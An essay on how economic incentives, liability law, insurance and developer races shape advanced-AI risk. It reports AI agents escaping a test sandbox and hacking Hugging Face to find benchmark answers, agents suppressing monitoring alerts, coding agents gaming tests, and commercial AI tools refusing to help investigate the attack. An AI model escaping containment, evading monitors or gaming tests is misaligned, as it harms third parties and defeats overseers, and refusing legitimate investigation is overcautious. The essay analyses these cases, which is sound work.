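# How economic incentives shape the risks of advanced AI

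## How AI risk depends on incentives as well as on alignment

Companies decide how fast to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, how long to test them, whom to sell them to and what work to hand over to them. They make these decisions largely for profit, and under pressure from rivals, investors, customers and courts. The economics of AI risk is the study of how these pressures change the harm that advanced AI does. "Advanced" here means that a system matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Alignment research, a better-known technical field, is instead concerned with how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend.

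Economic incentives can make AI dangerous even as alignment improves. A developer (a company that builds AI models) can know how to align a system and still have reasons to skip the work. A perfectly obedient system can also do a great deal of damage if its owner profits from it.

### Whose goals

Alignment has two senses that are often confused. Operator alignment means that a system pursues the goals of whoever runs it. Social alignment means that it serves the interests of everyone it affects. The distinction comes from *Aligned with Whom?* by the economists Korinek and Balwit (2022), who call operator alignment "direct alignment".

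Operator alignment can fail at three steps. The operator has to work out what she wants, convey it to the system, and get the system to turn the goal into the right actions. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Ted builds a program to screen job applicants and removes race from its training data to avoid bias. The program still infers race from names, addresses and schools, and its decisions are biased.

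In another example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep users on a social network. He learns that it is polarising them politically and leaves it running. Mark got what he wanted, so this is a failure of social alignment only. If Mark is instead dismayed when he finds out, Korinek and Balwit count the same system, with the same effects, as a failure of operator alignment. Inspecting the software alone therefore could not settle whether it is aligned.

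Social alignment has the added difficulty of establishing what society wants. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no general method can turn conflicting individual preferences into a complete and consistent social ranking unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking, based on judgments that nearly everyone shares, such as that saving lives is good. A system that contradicts this ranking violates social alignment, but the standard does not determine what a system should do where people truly disagree.

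### From a trained model to a delegated task

An idea for an AI system passes through four separate decisions before it affects the world. Development is building a model. Release is making it available to outsiders. Adoption is using it in real work, whether by a deployer (a firm or public body) or an individual. Delegation is letting it act or decide without a person checking each step. Different people make these decisions for different reasons, and a capable model can stay at any stage for a long time. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser in testing, but OpenAI restricts it to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

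Delegating work to AI systems creates most of the danger from misalignment and also most of the commercial value. Korinek and Balwit point out that an agent's superior knowledge or speed is useful only if the agent is free to act, and that same freedom allows a misaligned agent to do damage.

In late 2026 AI systems are very capable, and people use them widely but unevenly. When the current version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index launched in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead in November with 65, according to PYMNTS. The index combines tests in coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Systems are less impressive on reliability. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on a test of factual recall that penalises invented answers, with 54 on a scale from −100 to +100 (Tom's Hardware,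 *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems while often missing what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it suggests that operator alignment remains unsolved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that leading systems had at least 700 million weekly users in February, including over half the population in some countries but probably under 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that top models are too expensive to be worth using for many tasks.

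### If someone published a solution tomorrow

Even if a method reliably made AI systems pursue their operators' goals, AI could still cause harm in four ways: developers might not use the method, they might release systems too early, obedient systems might harm third parties, or people might lose their economic position even though every system obeys. Which of these risks remain depends on what the method costs and who benefits from it.

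Developers would have every reason to adopt an alignment method that took no time or computing power and did not affect performance, because no company gains from a coding agent that games its tests instead of writing the software. Such a method would remove a large part of the risk, and alignment researchers are right to want one.

Suppose an alignment method takes four months to apply, or makes the system somewhat worse at its job (a loss researchers call the alignment tax). A developer will weigh that drawback against the harm it would itself suffer from misalignment, and may decide not to use the method. A company that loses control of its own system suffers along with everyone else, which gives it a reason to use the method, but only to the extent that the damage falls on the company.

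A firm's incentive to invest in safety depends on its place in the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that supplies one language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency adds its own safety training and competes for customers. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the agencies money, and more safety data makes them rarer. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little because its fees capture only part of the value of a safer model. Competition pushes the agencies towards safety, since an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. They generally invest more than would maximise their joint profit. The model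 covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes and any harm that costs the agencies nothing.

A costly alignment method can also lead a developer to release a system before checking that the method worked, even if the developer fully intends to align it. Bengio and colleagues list this under market failure, since in a competitive race a company that delays a model for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. They also report that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. This makes caution more expensive. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well these work over time.

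Even a free alignment method leaves the remaining two routes open if it serves only the operator. An obedient system can carry out surveillance, manipulate buyers or discriminate among loan applicants, and the more reliably it obeys, the more useful it is to an operator with bad intentions. It may be technically possible to align systems with society instead, but operators choose which systems to buy, and a system that declines profitable work to protect other people is worth less to them. Korinek and Balwit therefore treat operator alignment as mainly a problem of implementation and social alignment as one of governance, which involves enforcing existing norms and writing new ones where AI creates harms that the existing norms don't cover.

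The loss of economic position is a different kind of harm, because it can happen even when no system misbehaves and no operator breaks a rule. If enough firms buy AI to do work they used to pay people for, wages fall. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, an effect on others that works through market prices. Such effects do not by themselves show that anything has gone wrong, since lower wages also mean cheaper goods for somebody, and Korinek and Balwit say that a system that creates great value and displaces some jobs may be well worth having. But the gains may not reach the people who bear the losses. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, summarises a model by Athey and Morton in which workers in countries that import AI lose both jobs and purchasing power, while monopoly suppliers abroad collect the surplus. People whose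 work nobody needs may also lose the leverage they had from being able to withhold it.

### External cost and loss share

An external cost is harm that a decision causes to other people and that the decision-maker does not pay for. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI system that lets people make sexual images of others without their consent. The victims bear the cost, which is not included in the cost of developing the product. They argue that the incentive to prevent harm is weakest where the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. With AI, responsibility is also spread across the developer, the firm that builds an application on the model, the deployer and the user, and it is unclear how existing liability law will divide it.

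The loss share is the fraction of the expected harm from an AI system that comes back to the developer as a cost. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $15 billion by releasing a model a few months early, but the haste adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that costs the world $10 trillion. The developer can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss from haste is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. It releases early because it expects to come out $5 billion ahead. The expected loss to everyone, including the developer, is 1 percent of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. The loss share is therefore 10 percent, and the remaining $90 billion is the expected external cost.

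Nobody in this example is malicious, and the directors know the odds exactly. They would wait only if the added chance of disaster rose above 1.5 percent, but the expected harm exceeds the firm's 15 billion once that chance passes 0.15 percent. Across the tenfold range between those figures, the firm will take the risk at other people's expense. Directors who care about strangers, or about their own survival, would wait at lower levels of risk, and some surely do care. But their restraint would come from their character rather than the firm's financial incentives, and shareholders can replace them.

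### The benefits that developers do not capture

The example so far leaves out the customers. If they gain from having the model early, the release is worth more than 15 billion dollars. A developer that collects only part of that benefit could make the opposite error and build too little or too slowly. This distortion is as real as the external cost, and economists have studied it for much longer.

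The best-known estimate of how much of an innovation's value goes to the innovator is from Nordhaus (2004), *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. An inventor who cuts the cost of making something can keep part of the saving as profit but must pass on the rest in lower prices, and imitators then reduce the profit. Nordhaus compared profit margins with productivity growth in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001. He judged that innovators kept about 7 percent of the gain at first, and that this share shrank by about 20 percent a year. Over the life of an innovation, that comes to 2.2 percent of its value to society, though his estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

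The figure counts only profit above the normal return on investment, and Nordhaus assumed the rate of decay because his data could not determine it. According to a short post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the share is probably above 2 percent but still well below the whole. It also varies by industry. Nordhaus notes that drug companies appear to keep a substantial part of the value they create, and that information is hard to profit from because copying it costs so little. AI developers could resemble either. The high fixed costs and data advantages that Agrawal and colleagues describe favour a few large suppliers, who could keep a larger share.

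If the firm's 15 billion dollar gain is 2.2 percent of the benefit, early release is worth about 680 billion to society, far more than the expected loss of 100 billion, which reverses the example's conclusion. In general, the firm releases when its gain G > s × p × L, where s is the firm's share of the loss, p is the added probability of disaster and L is the total loss. Society's gain is G/k, where k is the share of the benefit that the firm captures, so society is better off when G > k × p × L. The two tests agree if s equals k. The firm releases too readily if s is smaller than k, and holds back when it should release if s is larger.

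Nordhaus's number is an average over whole innovations, and the example concerns only a few months of one, so it doesn't follow that AI companies are too cautious. Customers who can buy a similar model from a rival lose little by waiting, and what the firm gains by reaching them first is not a gain to society. For speed alone, k may therefore be far above 2.2 percent, and may even exceed 100 percent. The low figure fits better where a discovery is new and others can copy it, as with a scientific tool or an alignment method. Markets could easily produce both too much haste and too little safety research.

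More elaborate models do not settle the direction either. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies firms that hand computing capacity A to an AI agent, which diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without doing the work behind it. The agent chooses b to maximise

m(X) × Π(A − b) + f(b),

where Π is the firm's profit, f(b) is the score from the unauthorised task, and m(X) is the fraction of profit that the owners can expect to keep. That fraction falls as total diversion X rises, because diversion makes a loss common to all firms more likely. Prices hold diversion back to some extent: when agents divert more, firms want less labour, wages fall, and the useful work still being done becomes more profitable at the margin. The common loss pulls the other way, since it cuts profit and leaves the score untouched.

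With a single sector, and under conditions that Pinter sets out, private investment in AI capacity is too high because each investor takes the common risk as given. With two sectors, the result can reverse. Using more AI to make devices makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, which draws agents in the software sector back to useful work, so total diversion falls. The reversal depends on the two goods being hard to substitute for each other. Pinter's case is a numerical example that was not estimated from data, so it shows that the reversal is possible but gives little evidence of whether it happens. In that example, a small charge on AI capacity in one sector raises welfare, while a charge on the other sector lowers it.

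## Who pays for the harm: courts, insurers and customers

The developer in the trillion-dollar example had a loss share of 10 percent because a disaster would cost it everything it owned. But most harm to strangers costs a developer nothing unless someone makes it pay. A court can award damages, an insurer can charge a careless firm more, and customers can buy from someone else. These all raise the loss share for ordinary accidents, but they do much less about the very large accidents that people fear most from advanced AI.

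### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. The exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, and ran in a sandbox, a computing environment with no intended route to the internet. The AI agents (systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own) still reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the exercises. Hugging Face's investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that looked connected to hacking benchmarks like ExploitGym.

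The damage could have been far worse, but at first Hugging Face had to clean it up alone. Commercial AI tools refused to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish an investigation from an intrusion, so the company ran an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*). OpenAI then had its own costs, including an investigation, tighter sandboxes and pauses in its work.

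Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, chose not to sue. He asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents did and for $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to use in building defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either when Jacobs wrote. The Russian-language report *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) says Delangue later told CNN that talks were going well, and that a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the wish for a long court fight with a leading AI developer. Without a lawsuit, anything OpenAI gives will depend on goodwill and publicity at least as much as on the harm, so a victim with less publicity would have less bargaining power.

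### What a victim has to prove

If Hugging Face had sued, it would most likely have claimed negligence. A firm is negligent if it fails to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm, and the victim must show that this failure caused the loss. The American judge Learned Hand put this test in economic terms in 1947, saying that a firm should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. A firm that passes the test owes nothing, even if an accident happens.

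In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil thinks Hugging Face's best argument for negligence would be that OpenAI acted unreasonably in relaxing the safeguards. But he doubts that this was clearly unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew and the benefits of testing a less constrained model. Developers cannot yet verify whether a model is aligned, so there is no settled standard of care to judge them by. The defendant also holds most of the evidence.

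The case would be much easier if a human employee had done the hacking, because employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Weil points out that this rule does not cover AI agents, because they are neither employees nor persons with legal duties. If lawmakers extended it to them, he expects that OpenAI would be liable here, since the agents were pursuing the high score that OpenAI had set as their task. He compares them to a bouncer who breaks a patron's arm while working the door, for which the nightclub is liable. But even the extended rule could fail to cover the worst form of misalignment, in which a model pursues some goal of its own. That model would be more like a bouncer who leaves his post to attack a romantic rival, for which the nightclub would not be liable.

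Computer-crime law has a similar gap. The main US federal statute on hacking requires intent, and no court has decided how to establish intent when a program breaks in without a human's instruction, according to law firms cited in Cyprus Mail's *Who pays when autonomous AI agents hack corporate networks?* (2026). In an August ruling on AI agents, an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win a claim under that statute against the AI company Perplexity, but those agents were acting for human users.

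Negligence should become easier to prove as incidents accumulate. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects that OpenAI can point to the lack of precedent, a defence that later defendants will not have (The Straits Times, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*). Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

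All of this assumes that the victim knows whom to sue. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in detail but could not identify the model behind it. OpenAI identified it five days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a harder, hypothetical case, in which a homeowner asks an AI assistant to improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from several other companies, and the group uses a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody recognises the one that approved the plan.

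The effect on the loss share is simple to write down. Let π be the probability that victims identify the developer, win and collect. If L is the harm and W is everything the developer owns, then the share that comes back through the courts is

s = π × min(L, W) / L.

The loss share is 100 percent for a small accident that victims can always trace. In the trillion-dollar example, W is a tenth of L, so the loss share is 10 percent. If victims succeed only one time in four, it falls to 2.5 percent.

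Arbel and colleagues propose raising π by having AI agents act through a new kind of company, an "A-corp", with human owners on record. Agents would need the company's digital certificate to sign a contract or spend its money, so each such action could be traced to an owner. This would help more with ordinary commerce than with agents like those in the July break-in, which used stolen credentials and had no need for a company's certificate.

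### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply this rule to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, and to people who keep wild animals. Weil and Porcaro both want to extend it to advanced AI because they think some of the danger remains whatever precautions a developer takes.

Economists have a further argument for strict liability, which is that it affects whether and how often a firm does something risky, as well as how carefully. Negligence affects only the care the firm takes. Suppose a test is worth $5 million to a developer and, even with every reasonable precaution, has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $10 million. A careful developer owes nothing under negligence, so it runs the test. Under strict liability it expects to pay for the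 damage, so it cancels the test.

But making a developer pay for all the harm can discourage some worthwhile tests when outsiders share the benefits. If other companies learned lessons worth $20 million about their defences from the same test, cancelling it would be a mistake. Yet the developer might receive little of that value, as Nordhaus found that firms generally collect only a small part of the value of their innovations. This problem seems particularly likely with safety tests.

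American law already makes companies strictly liable for some defects in their products, which is one reason OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product. OpenAI faces 41 lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, in which Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people. Its safety system had flagged Van Rootselaar's conversations about gun violence the year before, and the company closed the account without telling the police. The plaintiffs allege that two employees saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities. OpenAI answers that the case did not meet its threshold for a report, that constitutional free speech protections cover chatbot conversations, and that ChatGPT is a "dynamic online service" and therefore not subject to product liability, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). If courts accept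 that ChatGPT is not a product, plaintiffs will lose the easiest existing route to strict liability for chatbots.

### Harm larger than the firm

Liability law cannot make a firm pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for takes too little care and too many risks.

Strict liability can do worse than negligence here. Suppose an $8 billion precaution would cut the chance of the $10 trillion accident from 1 percent to half a percent, reducing expected harm by $50 billion. Under strict liability, the trillion-dollar firm pays for an accident whether or not it took the precaution. The precaution therefore saves it only half a percent of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, so the firm skips it. Under negligence, a firm that skips the precaution expects to lose 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10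 billion, while a firm that takes it owes nothing for an accident, so spending the $8 billion is cheaper.

The advantage depends on a court knowing that the precaution was reasonable and noticing that the firm left it out, and Weil thinks courts cannot yet do this for AI. The advantage also disappears if the precaution costs $12 billion, because the firm would then skip it under either rule, although the world would still gain $38 billion from it. After a catastrophe bad enough to destroy the courts or kill the plaintiffs, nobody could collect damages.

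### Charging for near misses

In a 2024 working paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes a way around this limit. When an AI system causes a small harm in a way that could have been catastrophic, courts would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked. The developer can still pay before a catastrophe happens, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to be careful earlier. Under this approach, damages for the Hugging Face break-in would depend less on the five datasets than on what else similar agents might have done.

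The proposal works best when near misses are much more likely than the disaster itself. In the trillion-dollar example, haste adds a 1 percent chance of disaster and an expected external cost of $90 billion. Suppose it also adds a 10 percent chance of a near miss. To charge the firm the missing $90 billion on average, courts would have to award $900 billion after each near miss, almost everything the firm owns. If near misses were less than nine times as likely as the disaster, even bankrupting the firm every time would be too small a penalty.

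Lawyers also object that American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that, under the Constitution, such awards should rarely exceed single-digit multiples of the ordinary damages, which are almost by definition small after a near miss. Legislatures could relax the conduct requirement but not the constitutional limit. A judge or jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and experts disagree enormously about that probability.

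I think the most serious practical problem is disclosure.

A company that expects a huge penalty for each near miss has a strong reason not to disclose it. Outsiders learned who attacked Hugging Face only because OpenAI told them.

### What California wants from OpenAI

A government can sue even when the victim will not. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's Office accused OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the break-in that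 its agents had escaped. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a nonprofit law group had made a similar claim in a separate suit in September.

California also argues that businesses, governments and private citizens should not have to bear the external costs of AI companies' experiments, which now force them to spend money protecting their computers. Few of them could sue on their own, because each has lost only a little and would struggle to trace the loss to one developer.

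California wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these were successful attacks. If a court counted each incident as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties for 80 incidents would total $400,000, which is negligible for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count more violations than that, but the demand for profits matters more. In the earlier formula, a firm releases when its gain G exceeds s × p × L. Penalties raise the right-hand side slightly, whereas taking away the profits removes G.

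OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out his company for a problem every major AI lab has found. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California disputes that OpenAI cooperated, and says the company had made only 27 of the incidents public when the state sued. No court has ruled on these claims. Pusateri's objection to OpenAI being singled out has some force, since Anthropic and Meta have reported break-ins by their own models. But one would also expect all the major developers to share this failing if none of them paid much for it.

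### Why insurers cannot cover everything

Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy for firms that cannot pay. If a developer had to insure against the whole $10 trillion accident, a fair premium for the 1 percent risk would be $100 billion, due before anything went wrong. The developer would not pay that to gain $15 billion by releasing early. But for the premium to encourage care, the insurer must be able to tell careful developers from careless ones. The insurer also needs enough money to cover the claim, and American property and casualty insurers together hold roughly $1 trillion in surplus to back all their policies, including those on homes, cars and businesses.

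The cover on sale is far smaller. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began backing policies, arranged by the start-up Armilla, that pay businesses for losses from chatbot errors. Other insurers are reducing their exposure. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower.

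Insurers most fear losses that arrive together. If an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 percent chance per year of losing $10 million to an AI failure, it can expect to pay $1 billion a year. If the failures are independent, annual payouts will rarely differ from that by more than $300 million, and the insurer can plan for them. If all the businesses use the same model and a single flaw makes them fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 billion in the other. The expected loss is the same, but the insurer now needs about 75 times as much money on hand. Selling more policies does not help, because the same flaw would trigger claims on all of them.

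Nuclear power had a similar problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American operators buy $500 million of insurance per site from a pool of private insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. The act caps the industry's liability at the combined total, about $16 billion. Because operators share the cost, each has a financial interest in its rivals' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

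A similar pool could give AI developers a reason to watch each other, but it would leave the worst losses with the public. Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at over 20 trillion yen, several times what the American pool could pay. AI risk is also harder to pool, because only a few leading developers could share the cost, and their systems change every few months, so insurers have little relevant history to set a price from.

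### Whether safety sells

Customers can punish an unsafe product without going to court. A business whose chatbot gives bad advice soon hears about it and can switch suppliers. This is the best argument that markets make AI safer, and Tsoy's supply-chain model shows when it holds.

In the model, travel agencies use one provider's language model and compete for customers. An agency's cost c for each booking includes the average cost of accidents, which it can lower with more safety training, though each further reduction takes more data. With two agencies, the first one's sales per customer in the market are

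q₁ = (2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂) / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ)),

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their services are. Its profit, before fees and safety spending, is the size of the market times q₁². An agency therefore earns more when its own costs fall and when its rival's costs rise.

The agencies spend so much on safety partly because it wins business from each other, and this motive is stronger the more alike their services are. In an illustrative case, γ is 0.5, both agencies' costs are 0.4, and the market is scaled so that each earns $57.6 million. If one agency's safety work lowers its cost to 0.3, its profit rises by $28.4 million and its rival's falls by $6.2 million, a joint gain of $22.2 million before paying for the work. The agency would therefore spend $25 million on the work, even though this lowers their joint profit. "Too much" safety here means more than is best for the industry's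 profits, which may still be too little for everyone else.

By contrast, the provider has too little incentive to do safety work, even though that work makes the model safer for everybody at once. If the work lowers both agencies' costs from 0.4 to 0.3, their joint profit rises by $41.6 million. Competition also pushes the price of a booking down from 0.64 to 0.58, so travellers keep more than half of the saving. If bargaining gives the provider half of the agencies' extra profit, it will spend at most $20.8 million on work worth at least twice that.

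Tsoy finds that making the provider liable for accidents changes the results little, presumably because the provider and the agencies can adjust the fee to reflect who pays. A minimum safety standard does raise investment, but a strict one lowers profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

### Failures that customers never see

Tsoy's agencies care about accidents because accidents cost them money, and they see enough accidents to know which model is safer. Buyers can't judge rare failures this way. A buyer who tries a system n times without a failure can be about 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n. After a thousand such trials, that limit is 0.3 percent, and she still can't tell a system that fails disastrously once in a million uses from one that never does. She therefore has no reason to pay more for the safer system, so the developer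 has no commercial reason to make it.

The Hugging Face break-in was even harder for customers to see. It happened during testing, before any sale, and the victim was not involved in the test as a customer. California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately leaves them off when it trains and experiments. There are good reasons to test a model without safeguards, but a company responding only to customer pressure would follow the same pattern. Customers can even push against safety, as when commercial tools refused to examine the attack and Hugging Face turned to a model that would.

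Failures that customers notice can have the same cause as failures they don't. A coding agent that cheats on its tests annoys paying customers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to cheat on a test. A developer that fixed this behavior to please its customers might have prevented the break-in too. But it might fix only the cheating that customers notice. OpenAI reported in October that some agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press.

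### How prices affect a misaligned agent

In Pinter's model, markets also act on the AI agents themselves. An agent divides its computing capacity between useful work, a, and an unauthorised task, b. It values its firm's profit as well as its score on the unauthorised task, perhaps because revenue pays for its computing. It diverts capacity up to the point where

m(X) × Π′(a) = ψ / (b₀ + b).

The left side is the profit from one more unit of useful work, reduced for the risk of a common loss. The right side is the extra score from one more unit of diversion, where ψ and b₀ are constants. This extra score shrinks as b grows, because each additional point takes more capacity.

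Prices restrain diversion by way of wages, an effect Pinter calls price discipline. Diversion reduces the amount of useful AI that workers have, and because the number of workers in the model is fixed, wages fall until firms hire them all. This fall in wages can greatly increase the value of useful AI. Suppose that a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by 0.6 percent, and a 1 percent increase in useful AI raises it by 0.3 percent. Halving the amount of useful AI then raises its marginal profit by about 19 percent if wages stay the same, and by about 62 percent once they fall.

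The risk of a common loss weakens this discipline. If q is the probability of the loss and ρ is the fraction of output that survives it, the expected fraction of output that survives is m = 1 − q + ρq. A 10 percent chance of losing half of output makes m equal to 0.95, so useful work is worth 5 percent less to the agent, while its score on the unauthorised task is worth as much as before. More diversion raises q, which lowers m and makes further diversion more attractive.

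This feedback can produce two stable outcomes from the same starting conditions. If agents expect little diversion elsewhere, the common risk is low, useful work is more rewarding, and they divert little. If they expect a lot, useful work is less rewarding and they divert a lot. Either expectation turns out to be correct. When Pinter holds the probability of a common loss fixed, only one outcome remains.

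Investors in the one-sector model buy too much AI capacity because each ignores the effects on everyone else. More capacity raises wages, which weakens price discipline. It also raises the common risk, which is harmful in itself and makes diversion more tempting. With two sectors, some side effects can be good. For example, more AI in device making can draw software agents back to useful work. The device makers receive none of that benefit, so in Pinter's example they invest too little. A fall in total diversion may still not make the world safer if diversion is more dangerous in one sector than in the other.

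Similarly, if every firm pays for more verification of its agents, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and some of the improvement disappears. Pinter finds that people can still end up better off if all firms move a little money from AI capacity to verification at the same time.

To estimate how large these effects might be, Pinter asked leading language models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers imply a single outcome, with little diversion and little added danger from the common risk, while their pessimistic scenarios imply much larger losses. These numbers are guesses, which Pinter treats as exploratory, and they come from the kind of system whose behaviour is in question. A more basic uncertainty is whether real agents value their firm's profit at all. Price discipline does not influence an agent that cares only about its score, and the agents that broke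 into Hugging Face were taking a test, with no profit at stake.

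## How a race between developers changes speed and safety

A developer deciding when to release a model weighs its profit against its share of the harm, but it must also consider its rivals. If most of the reward goes to whoever is first, a developer that waits can lose its lead as well as a few months of revenue. Economists call this a race because each developer gains at the others' expense by moving faster.

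Most models of an AI race predict that developers will go faster and take more risk than they would if they decided together. But in a model from September 2026, purely selfish developers can hold back without any law requiring it. The predictions differ largely because the models are based on different assumptions about what a rival does when a developer slows down.

### The simplest race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

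A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The number e, for enmity, measures how much the team minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses a similar model for firms, suggests that a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because coming first may not be worth that much, or because the disaster may threaten an economy that every firm depends on.

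Suppose the leading team is 0.2 ahead of the runner-up, e is 0.5, and both teams know this. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.2. That would give the runner-up a payoff of about s − 0.2, while letting the leader win would give it 0.5 × s. The two payoffs are equal when s is 0.4. If the leader is any safer than that, the runner-up overtakes it, so the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Halving the lead to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster to 80 percent.

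Extra teams make a close runner-up more likely. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two teams is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five.

The argument has five premises. The first team to finish gets a prize that later teams don't. Safety work slows a team down. Doing less of it raises the chance of disaster. A disaster hurts every team, so a team can't protect itself by dropping out. Finally, the teams choose separately and can't enforce an agreement.

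The first two premises are the easiest to doubt. Customers can switch to a better model released later, and some safety work makes a product more useful, as with the travel agencies that compete to have fewer chatbot accidents. The race argument applies only to safety work that customers won't pay for.

### More developers, and racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models developers racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each developer divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe once someone builds it. If the same total resources are divided among more developers, each puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

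The model also has a critical number of developers, above which they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. A simple example, with made-up numbers, shows how this can happen. Let the prize be worth 100, let a catastrophe cost every developer 50, and let the chance of catastrophe be 40 percent whoever wins. With n equal developers, each expects

(0.6 × 100) / n − 0.4 × 50 = 60/n − 20.

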